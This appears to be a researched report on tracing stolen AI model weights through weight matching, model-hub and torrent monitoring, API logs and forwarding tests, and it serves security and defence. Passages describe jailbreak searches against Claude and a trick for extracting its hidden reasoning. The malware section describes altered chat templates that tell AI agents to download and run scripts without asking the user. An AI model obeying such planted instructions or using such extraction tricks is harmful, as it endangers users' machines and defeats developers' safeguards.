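Comparing weights is easiest when the suspected distiller publishes its own. After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could in principle have compared Fable 5's weights with those of Moonshot's open-weight models, such as Kimi K3. A clear mismatch would have supported the accusation of distillation rather than weight theft.

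Someone who has stolen a model can also distil it on their own machines and publish only the new model. Comparing the weights would then reveal no link, and the developer's records would contain no suspicious accounts. If a rival's model closely imitates the stolen one and the logs contain nothing that could explain it, theft becomes more likely but isn't proved, because the rival may have bought records of other people's conversations with the original.

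### What a match proves

A strong weight match shows that two models share an ancestor. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. This hardly matters for a closed model, because its developer can produce dated training records. Shared ancestry can still have an innocent explanation if the developer released an open-weight model from the same pretraining run or licensed the weights to a partner, so the developer should compare the suspect with those models first. If the suspect is closest to the stolen version, and nobody outside the company had permission to hold that version, the match is very good evidence that its weights got out.

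A match doesn't show who stole the weights. A start-up might have downloaded the model from someone who lied about its origin, and a hub user might have copied it from another hub. A match also doesn't date the theft, though the exact version can help. If the copy matches a snapshot that the developer kept on one server for two weeks in May, investigators know which server and which two weeks to examine.

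A match based only on a service's answers is also weaker because the service may be forwarding its customers' prompts to the developer's own model through an ordinary account. Its answers would then pass every test even though the service isn't running a stolen copy. The developer has to rule this out before accusing the operator.

Failing to find a match doesn't clear a suspect, because the holder may have disguised the copy or changed it in a way the test can't handle. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy, so their tool reports a lineage only at a probability of 90% or more and labels anything from 50 to 90% suggestive but inconclusive. A developer can use a lower bar to decide where to investigate, and keep the higher one for naming a company in public or going to court.

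It also has to convince people who can't see its weights. In the Pangu dispute, no neutral party could rerun the analysis. A developer could ask CAISI or AISI to compare the two models on its premises and publish only the result. HuRef offers a more technical solution, a cryptographic proof that a published fingerprint comes from particular weights, without revealing the weights. (The fingerprint itself is a computer-generated picture of a dog, and related models produce similar-looking dogs.)

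Planted pairs raise a similar doubt, since anyone can query a suspect, write down some of its odd answers and claim to have planted them. The developer can prevent this by publishing a separate hash of each pair on the day it plants them. It can later reveal a few pairs while keeping the rest secret for the next suspect, and anyone can check that the developer had recorded the revealed pairs before the dispute began.

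## Watching model hubs and file-sharing networks

A developer can't test a suspect model until somebody finds one, and the easiest places to look are the sites where people share models. Hugging Face is the largest of these model hubs. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 of its public model repositories, each a set of files with its own page. Bin Adil and Aamir gave a figure of 2.9 million for July, so users had added roughly 3,000 a day between then and the scan.

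This search finds copies that someone has published, including any that later leak from a thief who had kept the weights secret. It won't find a copy that a state keeps secret, but it costs little to run, so it makes sense even if the developer suspects a state.

### From an upload to a suspect

The search works best as a series of filters, with the cheap ones first so that the expensive ones only have to deal with a few models:

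1. A program asks the hub every few minutes for new and changed repositories. Changes matter because an uploader can publish something harmless and swap the files later.
2. It drops everything too small to hold the model. A 1,000 GB model shrinks to 500 GB at half a byte per parameter and 250 GB at a quarter of a byte. A cut-off of 100 GB leaves room for someone who has also deleted parts of it.
3. It reads the shapes of the matrices. Safetensors, a common file format for weights, starts each file with a header that lists every matrix's name and shape, so the program can fetch the header without the rest.
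4. It compares the hashes that the hub lists for large files with those of the stolen files, which finds exact copies without a download.
5. It downloads a small sample of the weights from each remaining model and compares them with the developer's own, using the tests described earlier.
6. If they match, a person asks the hub to preserve its records of the uploader and then to remove the files.
7. The program adds the match to a list and watches for re-uploads, fine-tuned versions and merges.

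The size filter can miss fine-tuned models, because people often publish them as adapters, small files that hold only the changes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, adapting two matrices in each of its 32 layers at a typical setting adds 131,072 numbers per matrix, or about 8.4 million in total. At two bytes each, the adapter takes up 17 MB, compared with about 14 GB for the full model. The program should therefore also check the shapes of the matrices in small files, since an adapter's matrices have to fit the model it modifies.

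Some uploaders publish only the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, which is useless without the original. Comparing this file directly with the stolen weights shows little, so the developer has to add its own weights to the file and check whether the sum is a working model.

| What someone uploads | Size compared with the original | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
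| Exact copy | the same | file hashes |
| Copy split into different files | the same | shapes, then a weight sample |
| Compressed copy | a quarter to a half | shapes, then a weight sample |
| Fine-tuned version or merge | usually the same | shapes, then a weight sample |
| Adapter | often under 1% | shapes that fit the original's layers |
| Difference file | the same | a working model after adding the original |

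### What the hub can do

The hub can do some of this matching itself, and it can also see private repositories that outsiders can't. Matching exact files is simple even across sites. After Hugging Face had disabled the five malicious repositories that Düzgün found, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) looked for the same files on Ollama, another site that distributes models. It fetched only a list of hashes and found one that matched a malicious file, which people had downloaded from Ollama 173 times. The same check would work for exact copies of stolen weights.

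Hugging Face could probably also recognize uploaded copies of the stolen weights, because its storage system splits files into chunks of about 64 KB and keeps identical chunks only once. A developer could compute the hashes of its own model's chunks and give them to the hub without handing over any weights. A 1,000 GB model has about 15 million chunks, and the hashes of a random 15,000 would be enough to catch a full copy, even one split into different files. They wouldn't catch a compressed or fine-tuned copy. The developer should share the list only with the hub's staff, because anyone who had it could confirm that a leak was real.

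A hub's content policy may help the developer less than its wording suggests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Yet in July it hosted more than 6,500 models, about one in 450, with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the refusals. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same creator's other abliterated GLM-5.3 stayed up, although users had to accept conditions to get the files. Hugging Face didn't explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated the two differently.

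The ban seems to depend on what an uploader says a model is for. A stolen general-purpose model with a neutral description might not violate it, however dangerous the model is. The developer therefore has to argue mainly that it owns the files.

American copyright law gives the developer a quick way to request removal. A site that removes files promptly after a proper notice keeps its protection from copyright liability, so most sites comply. But it is unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights, which a training process produces without a human author. The uploader can also object, and the site then normally restores the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues, so the developer should have a lawsuit ready before it sends the notice. A trade secrets claim may be stronger, but using one to force removal usually requires a court order.

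### Torrents and private channels

BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, has no central host that could remove a file. Users download pieces of the file from each other, and they need only a short string of text called a magnet link to find it. A 1,000 GB model takes about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, a common home connection speed, so its size offers little protection.

The developer can check whether a torrent contains its weights without downloading them. People sharing the files pass around a list of file names, sizes and the hash of every piece. The developer can cut its own files into the same pieces, compute the hashes and compare. It can also see the internet addresses of the people sharing the files and give those addresses to the police, although many will be using services that hide their location. It can ask websites to remove the magnet link, but the link fits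 in a single message and anyone can post it again.

The developer mostly can't monitor invite-only groups, encrypted chats or direct sales, so it depends on informants, buyers who come forward, and investigators who pose as buyers. When someone offers to sell the weights, an investigator can ask for the numbers at particular positions in a particular matrix. A seller without the file can't answer correctly, and the developer can check any answer against its own copy in seconds.

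### Three leaks

NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022 an intruder broke into its code repositories, and its software and image model were soon circulating as torrents. The company confirmed the breach the next day. Users used a picture of the anime character Asuka to check that the leaked copy matched the paid service. An image generator starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, so the same model with the same prompt, seed and settings draws almost the same picture.

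NovelAI built its model on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model released that August, so free software for running Stable Diffusion already existed. Hobbyists adapted that software to the leaked model within days. About a month later an anonymous group published Anything V3, which users widely believed to descend from the leak, and others merged it into their own models. After several rounds of merging, a takedown request would have had to name hundreds of models, and many of their makers may not have known where the weights came from.

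Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to approved researchers. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The same day a user suggested adding the torrent's link to Meta's instructions for getting the model. A researcher with legitimate access compared the leaked files with the official ones and found they matched.

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of LLaMA as "unauthorized distribution", and Hugging Face did. Two weeks later Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the model, and GitHub took the script down the next day. Between the two requests, a programmer published llama.cpp, which ran the model on an ordinary laptop, and Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had trained to follow instructions. Alpaca came out ten days after the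 torrent appeared. Stanford had its own access to LLaMA, but it published its training data and method, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work.

A model called miqu appeared on Hugging Face on 28 January 2024, in a compressed version with 70 billion parameters. The uploader didn't say who had made it. Users noticed that it used the prompt format of the French company Mistral, and that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's paid model. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. He said the leaked copy carried a watermark but didn't describe it. Within days other users had converted miqu into a format suitable for further training and begun merging it with other models.

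Mistral had trained miqu from Meta's open-weight Llama 2, so comparing weights or filtering by their shapes would have matched both miqu and thousands of legitimate models to Llama 2. A developer that shares weights with partners can plant a different set of secret answers in each partner's copy to identify whose copy leaked.

### What removal achieved

On miqu's page, Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but he didn't demand the model's removal. He could take this mild approach because the model was old and Mistral was about to sell better ones.

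Meta's requests removed the easiest downloads and made it clear that LLaMA wasn't free for anyone to use. When researchers published Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, that spring, they released only a difference file, so that users would have to get the original weights from Meta. Respectable companies had a reason to avoid building products on the leaked copy until July, when Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. But the requests didn't affect the torrent, so anyone willing to ignore the licence could get the model throughout those four and a half months.

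Determined uploaders can also replace what a site removes. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reports that in November 2026 criminals created at least 3,501 pages on Hugging Face to lure video game players into installing malware. At one point they made more than 1,500 repositories in 11 hours, or more than two a minute. They seem to have expected to lose the pages within days and prepared each new batch in advance. A person sending takedown notices could not keep up with stolen weights re-uploaded at that speed, but automatic matching by hash or chunk could if the copies were exact.

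The three leaked models are limited precedents because they were small and far less capable than today's models. LLaMA's largest version has 65 billion parameters, which at half a byte each fit in 33 GB of memory, and some laptops have that much. A trillion-parameter model needs the server that rents for about $17,500 a month, so fewer hobbyists would run it or build on it. The leaked models could also do only modest harm, so hubs had little reason to search for every copy. Hugging Face would probably try much harder to remove a model that could break into company networks, and governments would press it to.

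### The Numbat files

In November 2026 a user called burner22 claimed to have leaked a frontier model on Hugging Face. The user offered 772 files in *numbat*, totalling 7.72 TB, and described them as a pretraining snapshot of Anthropic's next, still unreleased Mythos-class model.

burner22 claimed about 14 trillion parameters, while Hugging Face displayed 6.8 trillion. Compression could explain the difference, although it looks like a forger's mistake. The uploader said the files used NVFP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers. That averages 4.5 bits per number, so 7.72 TB would hold about 13.7 trillion. Software often packs two 4-bit numbers into one byte, and a counter that treats each byte as one parameter would show about half that total, or 6.9 trillion.

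A huge parameter count also doesn't show that a model is real. Hugging Face calculates the count from the tensor shapes in the file headers and never reads the weights. For example, the empty model *leviathan-19t* is listed with 19 trillion parameters, 15% more than an earlier empty model, *vacuum-16t*.

The uploader's other evidence was no better. The name Numbat had been public since March, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, which included a comment about a future "numbat" launch. The two commands offered as verification read only a header and an index file that the uploader had written. The uploader also claimed that every number decodes correctly, but so would random numbers in the right format. The uploader didn't post any sentences written by the model.

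Other details were odd too. Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its own chips, but the uploader said Anthropic used it to test the model on Amazon's Trainium2. The snapshot supposedly came from step 1,830,000 of about 1,960,000 in pretraining. But Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model until January, so a genuine snapshot could only have come from a different run.

By early December, nobody seems to have publicly established whether the files were real, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have commented on them. According to Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, Amodei said that neither a security incident nor any "credible concern" about one caused the training delay. That makes a known theft less likely, but he didn't mention Numbat. The files are probably fake, because the uploader showed so little and someone could easily have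 made it up.

Outsiders could have learned more from the first file, which is at most 10.6 GB. If it contains the table of word embeddings, they could check whether related words such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" have similar rows, as they do in any trained model. Random numbers would fail this test, but a forger could pass it by copying the table from an open-weight model. Comparing the table with those of popular open models would probably expose that. Full proof would require running the model, and holding its 7.72 TB in memory takes 55 H200 accelerators. The page showed 5,846 downloads in a month, but Hugging Face typically counts requests for small configuration files, so probably very few people downloaded the whole model.

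### Checking a claimed leak quietly

A developer can settle such a claim much faster than the public can. It knows its own model's layer count, vocabulary and number of experts (the parallel sub-networks in this kind of model), so checking the configuration file may be enough to expose a forger who guessed the design wrong. But a real thief could write a misleading configuration file, so the developer should also compare some weights. If the holder hasn't rearranged the weights, 500,000 of them are plenty, which is about 280 KB at 4.5 bits each. For Numbat, Anthropic would have compared the sample with its own snapshot nearest to step 1,830,000, if it had one. If a direct comparison finds no match, the developer can download more and use the tests that still work on shuffled weights.

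Checking an upload can reveal the developer's interest in it, because the hub keeps records of who downloads what. The developer can avoid drawing attention by taking the same small sample from every large new upload, as the filters above already do. The downloads should go through an ordinary account, and only a few employees need to know the result.

If a company denies nine fake leaks and answers the tenth with "no comment", people will conclude that the tenth is real. It is safer to give the same answer every time, such as "We don't comment on claimed leaks, and we investigate all of them." The company has to set this policy before the first fake appears. The policy can only delay disclosure of a real theft, because customers whose agents are at risk need to know about it, and a listed company must disclose it soon after judging it material.

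A removal request can confirm a leak too. A company that knows the files are fake can't honestly claim copyright in them, so observers will take a copyright notice as an admission. GitHub also publishes the notices it receives. The developer can instead ask for removal on grounds that apply to both real and fake files, such as misuse of its name or a risk that the repository contains malicious code. It should make the same request about every repository advertised as containing its weights. These requests lack the legal force of a copyright notice, so the developer needs a good relationship with the hub. If a real copy stays up, the developer should send the copyright notice and accept the publicity.

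Before removing a repository that contains the stolen weights, the hub should preserve the uploader's account details, login addresses and upload times. Removing the repository within minutes protects the public, but if its records are deleted too, investigators may lose their best lead.

### Malware in supposed models

Anyone who downloads a supposed leak also risks installing malware. In May 2026 a repository imitating Privacy Filter, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and said the attackers had probably inflated both. Its instructions told users to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) exposed the repository on 7 May,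 and Hugging Face disabled it. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar script, one of which advertised a model distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, evidently because the attackers thought a closed model's name would attract victims.

The five repositories in Düzgün's scan hid their attacks better. One uploader, Mir2k, added an 11 MB program for remotely controlling Windows computers to the end of two model files. The models chatted normally because the software that runs them ignores anything after the last weights. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the template that formats conversations so that the model's answers began with a command to unpack the program. Users had to paste the command into their computers themselves (黃, 2026, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*). The other three repositories, from an uploader called timdedid, targeted AI agents. Their altered template instructed the agents to download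 and run a script without asking the user.

People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November and 2,807 times by the 29th, when Hugging Face finished removing them. A download alone didn't infect anyone, so there were probably far fewer victims than downloads, although Düzgün's title calls the downloaders victims. The rate of five in 3.27 million may understate the problem because the scan focused on one file format.

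A hub's own scanners can miss simpler tricks. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a write-up on a personal site, describes a supposed language model with no weights, only a 10 KB file that gave an attacker control of the victim's computer. The model was online for three days in March, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. Nobody else seems to have confirmed the account.

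A leak of a famous closed model would be good bait for an attack, because the people most eager to open it are AI researchers, journalists, rival developers and the company's own security staff. Numbat's uploader supplied Python code for loading the model and suggested a setting that lets the code run on the user's machine. The code may be harmless, but investigators can check the claim without running it. Safetensors files hold only numbers and their descriptions, which a few lines of trusted code can read. Investigators should do even that on a separate computer with no passwords on it, and they shouldn't let an AI agent with access to their systems open the repository.

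## Watching API traffic and third-party services

Searching model hubs finds only published copies. Someone who keeps the stolen files private may still use the developer's API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests, and leave traces there. They may also sell the stolen model's answers through an ordinary-looking AI service.

No developer seems to have publicly traced a holder of stolen weights through API traffic or third-party services. The closest measured precedent is the detection of distillation campaigns.

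### What distillers' traffic looks like

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, has the most detailed figures. The company attributed new campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese laboratories and, for five of the laboratories, gave the number of exchanges (one request and its answer).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
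|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

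At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which is far more than almost anyone uses a chatbot. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six a day per account. A per-account usage limit would have caught Alibaba's accounts but missed Moonshot's.

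Developers have to work out which accounts belong together. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, Anthropic grouped the accounts by internet address, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and other companies had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic also traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers.

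The accounts' prompts also exposed them. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed its extraction with ordinary requests, but the extraction prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few skills, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Alibaba's accounts added a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that this shared prompt let Anthropic tie the accounts to a single effort. In a joint warning, US agencies list other signs, such as usage far out of proportion to the subscription price, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies also warn that distillers use several cloud companies and resellers that scramble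 the metadata, which makes it harder to group the accounts.

Even a developer that looks hard for misuse may undercount it at first. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu) reports that, in a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic put Alibaba's campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is 640,000 a day, while the September total comes to about 1.6 million a day. Even if all the exchanges in the letter fell in May or later, the remaining eight weeks would have had to average about 2.2 million a day to reach the September total. Either the campaign's daily rate more than tripled after 5 June, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed. Anthropic also said in June that Alibaba wanted capabilities of its Mythos Preview model, but in September it said it had seen no attempts against that model,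 which the public couldn't use.

Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that the day before Anthropic's report came out, China's commerce ministry had called the claims in the US agencies' warning groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies use too. In July, researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence for American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Anthropic's report is far more specific, with dates, counts and methods, but outsiders can't check it because only Anthropic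 has the logs. A developer that accused a company of running stolen weights on traffic evidence alone would face the same objection.

### Signs of a holder in the developer's logs

Developers detect distillers mostly by their high volume of requests, which someone who has the weights doesn't need. They might need only 200 requests to check whether the live model still matches their copy. Alibaba's distillation campaign made about 35 exchanges a second at its peak, so it sent that many in about six seconds.

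The table lists four signs that someone holding the stolen weights might leave. "Observed" means a company has reported the pattern in some other kind of case, since nobody has reported it for stolen weights.

| Sign | Observed or reasoned | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that compare the service with a private copy | reasoned | researchers or customers testing whether a model has changed |
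| Forbidden prompts that succeed at the first attempt | reasoned | someone copied or bought a working jailbreak |
| Accounts linked to the intrusion | observed with distillers | the account shares a reseller with the intruder, or somebody stole its key |
| A distillation campaign that suddenly ends | endings observed, but the link to theft is reasoned | a ban, a finished training run, or a move to another provider |

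Someone holding the stolen weights would compare their copy with the live model, because jailbreaks developed on the copy work best while the two have the same weights. Their requests would probably repeat a fixed set of prompts with the randomness turned off, ask for token probabilities if the service offers them, and return after each update. But honest people do this too. In *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested a reseller's "Gemini-2.5" on medical questions. It got 37% right, against 83.82% on the same test through Google's own API. To Google, that experiment may have looked much like someone checking a stolen copy. This pattern also won't appear if the thief took an unreleased model, because there is no live version to compare it with.

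A jailbreak that works on the first attempt is suspicious because jailbreaks usually come after many failures. One laboratory that was distilling Claude sent it more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Anthropic's defences rejected most of them, and the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Someone with the stolen weights could do much of that searching offline, although they couldn't use the weights to learn which tricks get past protections in the service's own software.

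A single successful jailbreak is weak evidence that someone developed it on the stolen copy. In the earlier example, one candidate prompt in 40,000 got past both the model's refusals and the classifier. If people sent a million such prompts a day, about 25 would get through by luck. Someone guessing would have a one in 1.6 billion chance of getting two different prompts through on the first attempt, but someone who had bought two jailbreaks wouldn't need luck. The developer can search its logs for earlier, failed versions of the same prompt. If it finds many, somebody probably developed the prompt on the live service. If it finds none, the prompt came from somewhere else, perhaps the stolen copy, but possibly an open-weight model or a competitor's service.

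Links to the intrusion are the strongest of the four signs. The developer knows the intruder's internet addresses, the login they used and perhaps a payment card, and can search for accounts that share any of them. However, an account may share an address with the intruder only because both used the same proxy service, which resells access and hides where requests come from. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi because all three companies used the same proxy services. The account's owner may also be another victim. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys during a break-in and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

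A company that has distilled a model for months has less reason to continue once it has the weights, so a campaign that stops soon after the theft may suggest that the company has them. But campaigns also stop or move for other reasons. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable after Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. A distiller may also send fewer requests because it buys other people's conversations, as the Chinese company SenseTime did for part of its distillation data.

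A partial stop in a laboratory's requests might be more revealing. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by saving the coded references to it that the service gives customers, then getting Claude to turn them back into text in new conversations. Someone with the weights wouldn't need this trick, because they can read the model's reasoning on their own machines. A laboratory that dropped the trick soon after a theft but kept sending other requests would therefore look more suspicious than one that left altogether. However, Anthropic has since been strengthening its defences against the trick, and a patch that worked would produce the same pattern.

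The developer can test any of these signs by searching for it in the months before the theft, when nobody had a copy. Suppose a search flags 40 accounts in the month before and 46 in the month after. Counts like these normally vary by about six from month to month, so chance could easily explain the increase. Chance probably wouldn't explain an increase to 90, but a new model release in the same month might, because it could change how people use the service.

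When an account seems to belong to whoever holds the stolen weights, closing it immediately may be a mistake. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove them together. Waiting is more useful after a theft, because the account may lead investigators to the copy. The developer can keep answering harmless requests from the account and block dangerous ones, which shouldn't look unusual to the person using it.

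### Services that may be running the copy

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer from the sample alert, hears about a chatbot called Wren whose answers closely resemble those of its stolen model. Wren might be running the stolen copy, running a model distilled from Alder's, or passing its customers' questions to Alder and showing them the replies.

The September report shows that forwarding is a realistic explanation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently sent Claude almost 300,000 requests over ten days from customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, and showed them Claude's answers. It also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. DeepSeek did something similar.

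A service's name also doesn't reliably show which model it supplies or who runs it. The CISPA result suggests that some resellers advertise a famous model and supply a worse one. MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so customers had no way to see that MiniMax was behind it.

### The unique-string check

Alder can separate forwarding from the other explanations by sending Wren something that nobody else would ever write, and then looking for it in its own logs. A random string of letters would work but might alert the operator, so it is better to hide the string in an ordinary request. Alder could ask for a delivery note for an invented order of eight odd items, each drawn at random from a list of 2,000. That gives more than 10^26 possible orders, so a repeat by accident is practically impossible. The check could then run like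 this:

1. Alder sends one such order to its own service through an ordinary customer account and makes sure its log search finds it. Without this step, an empty result might only mean that the search is broken.
2. It sends new orders, each different, to Wren from an account that nobody can connect with Alder, and notes when each answer arrives.
3. It searches its incoming requests for the orders, and asks any cloud companies that resell its models to do the same.
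4. When it finds an order, it compares the answer in its log with the answer Wren gave.

If the request reached Alder before Wren answered, and the two answers match, Wren forwarded it to Alder. Alder then knows which account sent it and can look for other accounts in the same group.

Finding the order in the logs isn't enough without the comparison. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, saved the conversations, and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. If Wren did the same with answers from a stolen copy, Alder's order would appear in its logs hours or days after Wren had answered. A developer that checked only for the string would wrongly conclude that Wren was a forwarder and stop looking.

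A missing order is also ambiguous, for several reasons:

- Wren may forward only some requests. If it forwards 5% at random, 60 orders would all miss about 5% of the time. If it forwards 1%, Alder would need about 300 orders for the same confidence.
- Wren may choose which requests to forward. DeepSeek looked for text that showed a customer was using a coding tool such as Claude Code, and relayed only selected customers from that group. No number of orders typed into an ordinary chat window would have revealed it.
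- Wren may rewrite or translate requests before passing them on. Alder should therefore search for the eight items in any wording and in the likeliest languages.
- The request may reach Alder's model through a cloud company whose logs Alder can't see. The distillers that Anthropic described in February spread their traffic across its API and other companies' clouds.
- Alder may no longer have the record, because some business customers' contracts require it to delete their requests immediately. Alder can avoid this by checking requests for the orders as they arrive, without storing them.

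A well-run check that finds nothing shows only that the answers came from somewhere else. They could have come from a distilled model, so Alder still needs the fingerprint tests.

Alder can combine the two, because a planted prompt is secret and therefore already unique. If Alder sends one to Wren, gets the planted answer, and never receives the prompt in its own traffic, the answer almost certainly came from a copy of the model. This avoids most of the problem with selective forwarding, because Alder tests the same request that produced the suspicious answer. Each test uses up one of Alder's secret prompts.

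Alder can also check Wren's answers for its watermark, which doesn't require logs. A stolen copy normally runs without the watermark, so if the answers carry it, Wren is forwarding or reselling, even if the request went through somebody else's cloud. A missing watermark is weaker evidence of a stolen copy, because Wren may have paraphrased the text.

| What Alder finds | Most likely explanation |
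|---|---|
| The order arrives before Wren answers, and the answers match | Wren forwarded this request |
| The order arrives later, or the answers differ | Wren is collecting training data, and its own answer came from elsewhere |
| No order arrives, and Wren gives no planted answers | a distilled or unrelated model, or a copy that has lost the planted pairs |
| No planted prompt arrives, but Wren gives several planted answers | a stolen copy, once Alder has ruled out resellers and licensed partners |

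If a test shows that Wren forwards requests to Alder, that clears Wren only for the requests Alder tested. An operator with a stolen copy and few chips might run the copy most of the time and forward the overflow to Alder on busy days. Alder should repeat the test at different hours and with different kinds of requests before closing the case.

### What cloud providers can see

If Wren runs a copy, it probably rents the machines. A cloud provider knows who pays for a server, how many accelerators it has, how heavily they are used and how much data goes in and out. It doesn't normally look at what is in the server's memory or on its disks. Customers can encrypt the disks with their own keys, and some recent accelerators can encrypt the memory too, so the provider can't read it. Some customers rent the whole physical machine, in which case the provider may have no software on it.

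Download size and traffic volume are weak evidence of which model a server is running. A server that produces 1,000 tokens a second sends out about 4 KB of text a second, or 350 MB a day, which is roughly the size of nine minutes of high-definition video. Loading the weights is more conspicuous because 1,000 GB has to arrive, but customers who download large open-weight models produce similar transfers. If 10,000 customers rent servers big enough for the stolen model and one of them has it, a test based on size and traffic that wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 100 false suspects.

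Providers can see more when customers use a managed service, where the customer uploads a model and the provider runs it. The provider's software has to read the files, so it could compare their tensor shapes and hashes with those the developer supplies. A careful thief would avoid such services, but someone who bought the weights from a thief, or downloaded them without knowing their origin, might use one.

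Cloud companies are therefore more useful for following a lead than for finding one. If the developer can give them the internet address where Wren is running, they can identify the customer, preserve the billing and connection records, and suspend the server. With a court order, they may be able to copy the disks. The developer should ask for that copy before the company suspends the server, because a holder who loses one server will probably delete whatever is on the others.

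Monitoring API traffic and third-party services doesn't work against a state that runs the stolen model on its own hardware. The state has no cloud account or paying customers, and its machines need no internet connection. It would appear in the developer's logs only if its staff used the live service to compare it with the copy or to try a jailbreak. Finding the copy would take spies, defectors or intercepted messages, which the developer doesn't have.

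Ordinary traffic from a country suspected of the theft is weak evidence of whether it has the stolen model. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects on Claude, most of them ordinary civilian science. A government that wanted to keep a stolen model secret would probably share it with very few people, so its universities would keep using the public service.

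### What customers give up

Searching for whoever holds the stolen weights means looking at what customers write, which can accidentally uncover private information. In the distillation cases, the requests that Chinese companies passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. In one case, DeepSeek's relay exposed live passwords for a Russian government database. In another, someone who thought they were using Kimi had submitted surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. NDTV Profit reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, said it would be "a large privacy scandal" if his company forwarded requests like that.

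His criticism seems fair, but these people had also never agreed to let Anthropic read their data, and Anthropic described some of it in a public report. The descriptions leave out names and probably served a good purpose. But a developer that investigates forwarding services will repeatedly obtain strangers' secrets, and it should decide beforehand who may read them and when to delete them.

Anthropic argues that safe access to its most capable models requires keeping some data, partly because researchers linked to hostile states have abused arrangements under which it stores nothing. Anthropic has an interest in keeping data, but its dating-app case supports the argument. A company ran thousands of false personas on Claude, and each conversation looked like harmless role play, so the fraud became visible only across many accounts. The case supports keeping records of who sent how much and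 when more strongly than it supports keeping the conversations themselves.

For a developer looking for a stolen copy, reading conversations at random would be a poor bargain. On a service with 100 million requests a day, rereading one in 1,000 would expose 100,000 requests a day to reviewers. If a holder sent 200 comparison prompts, the reviewers would have an 18% chance of seeing even one, and they probably wouldn't recognise it. (Rereading answers to catch jailbreaks is a better use of the same effort, because a harmful answer is suspicious by itself.)

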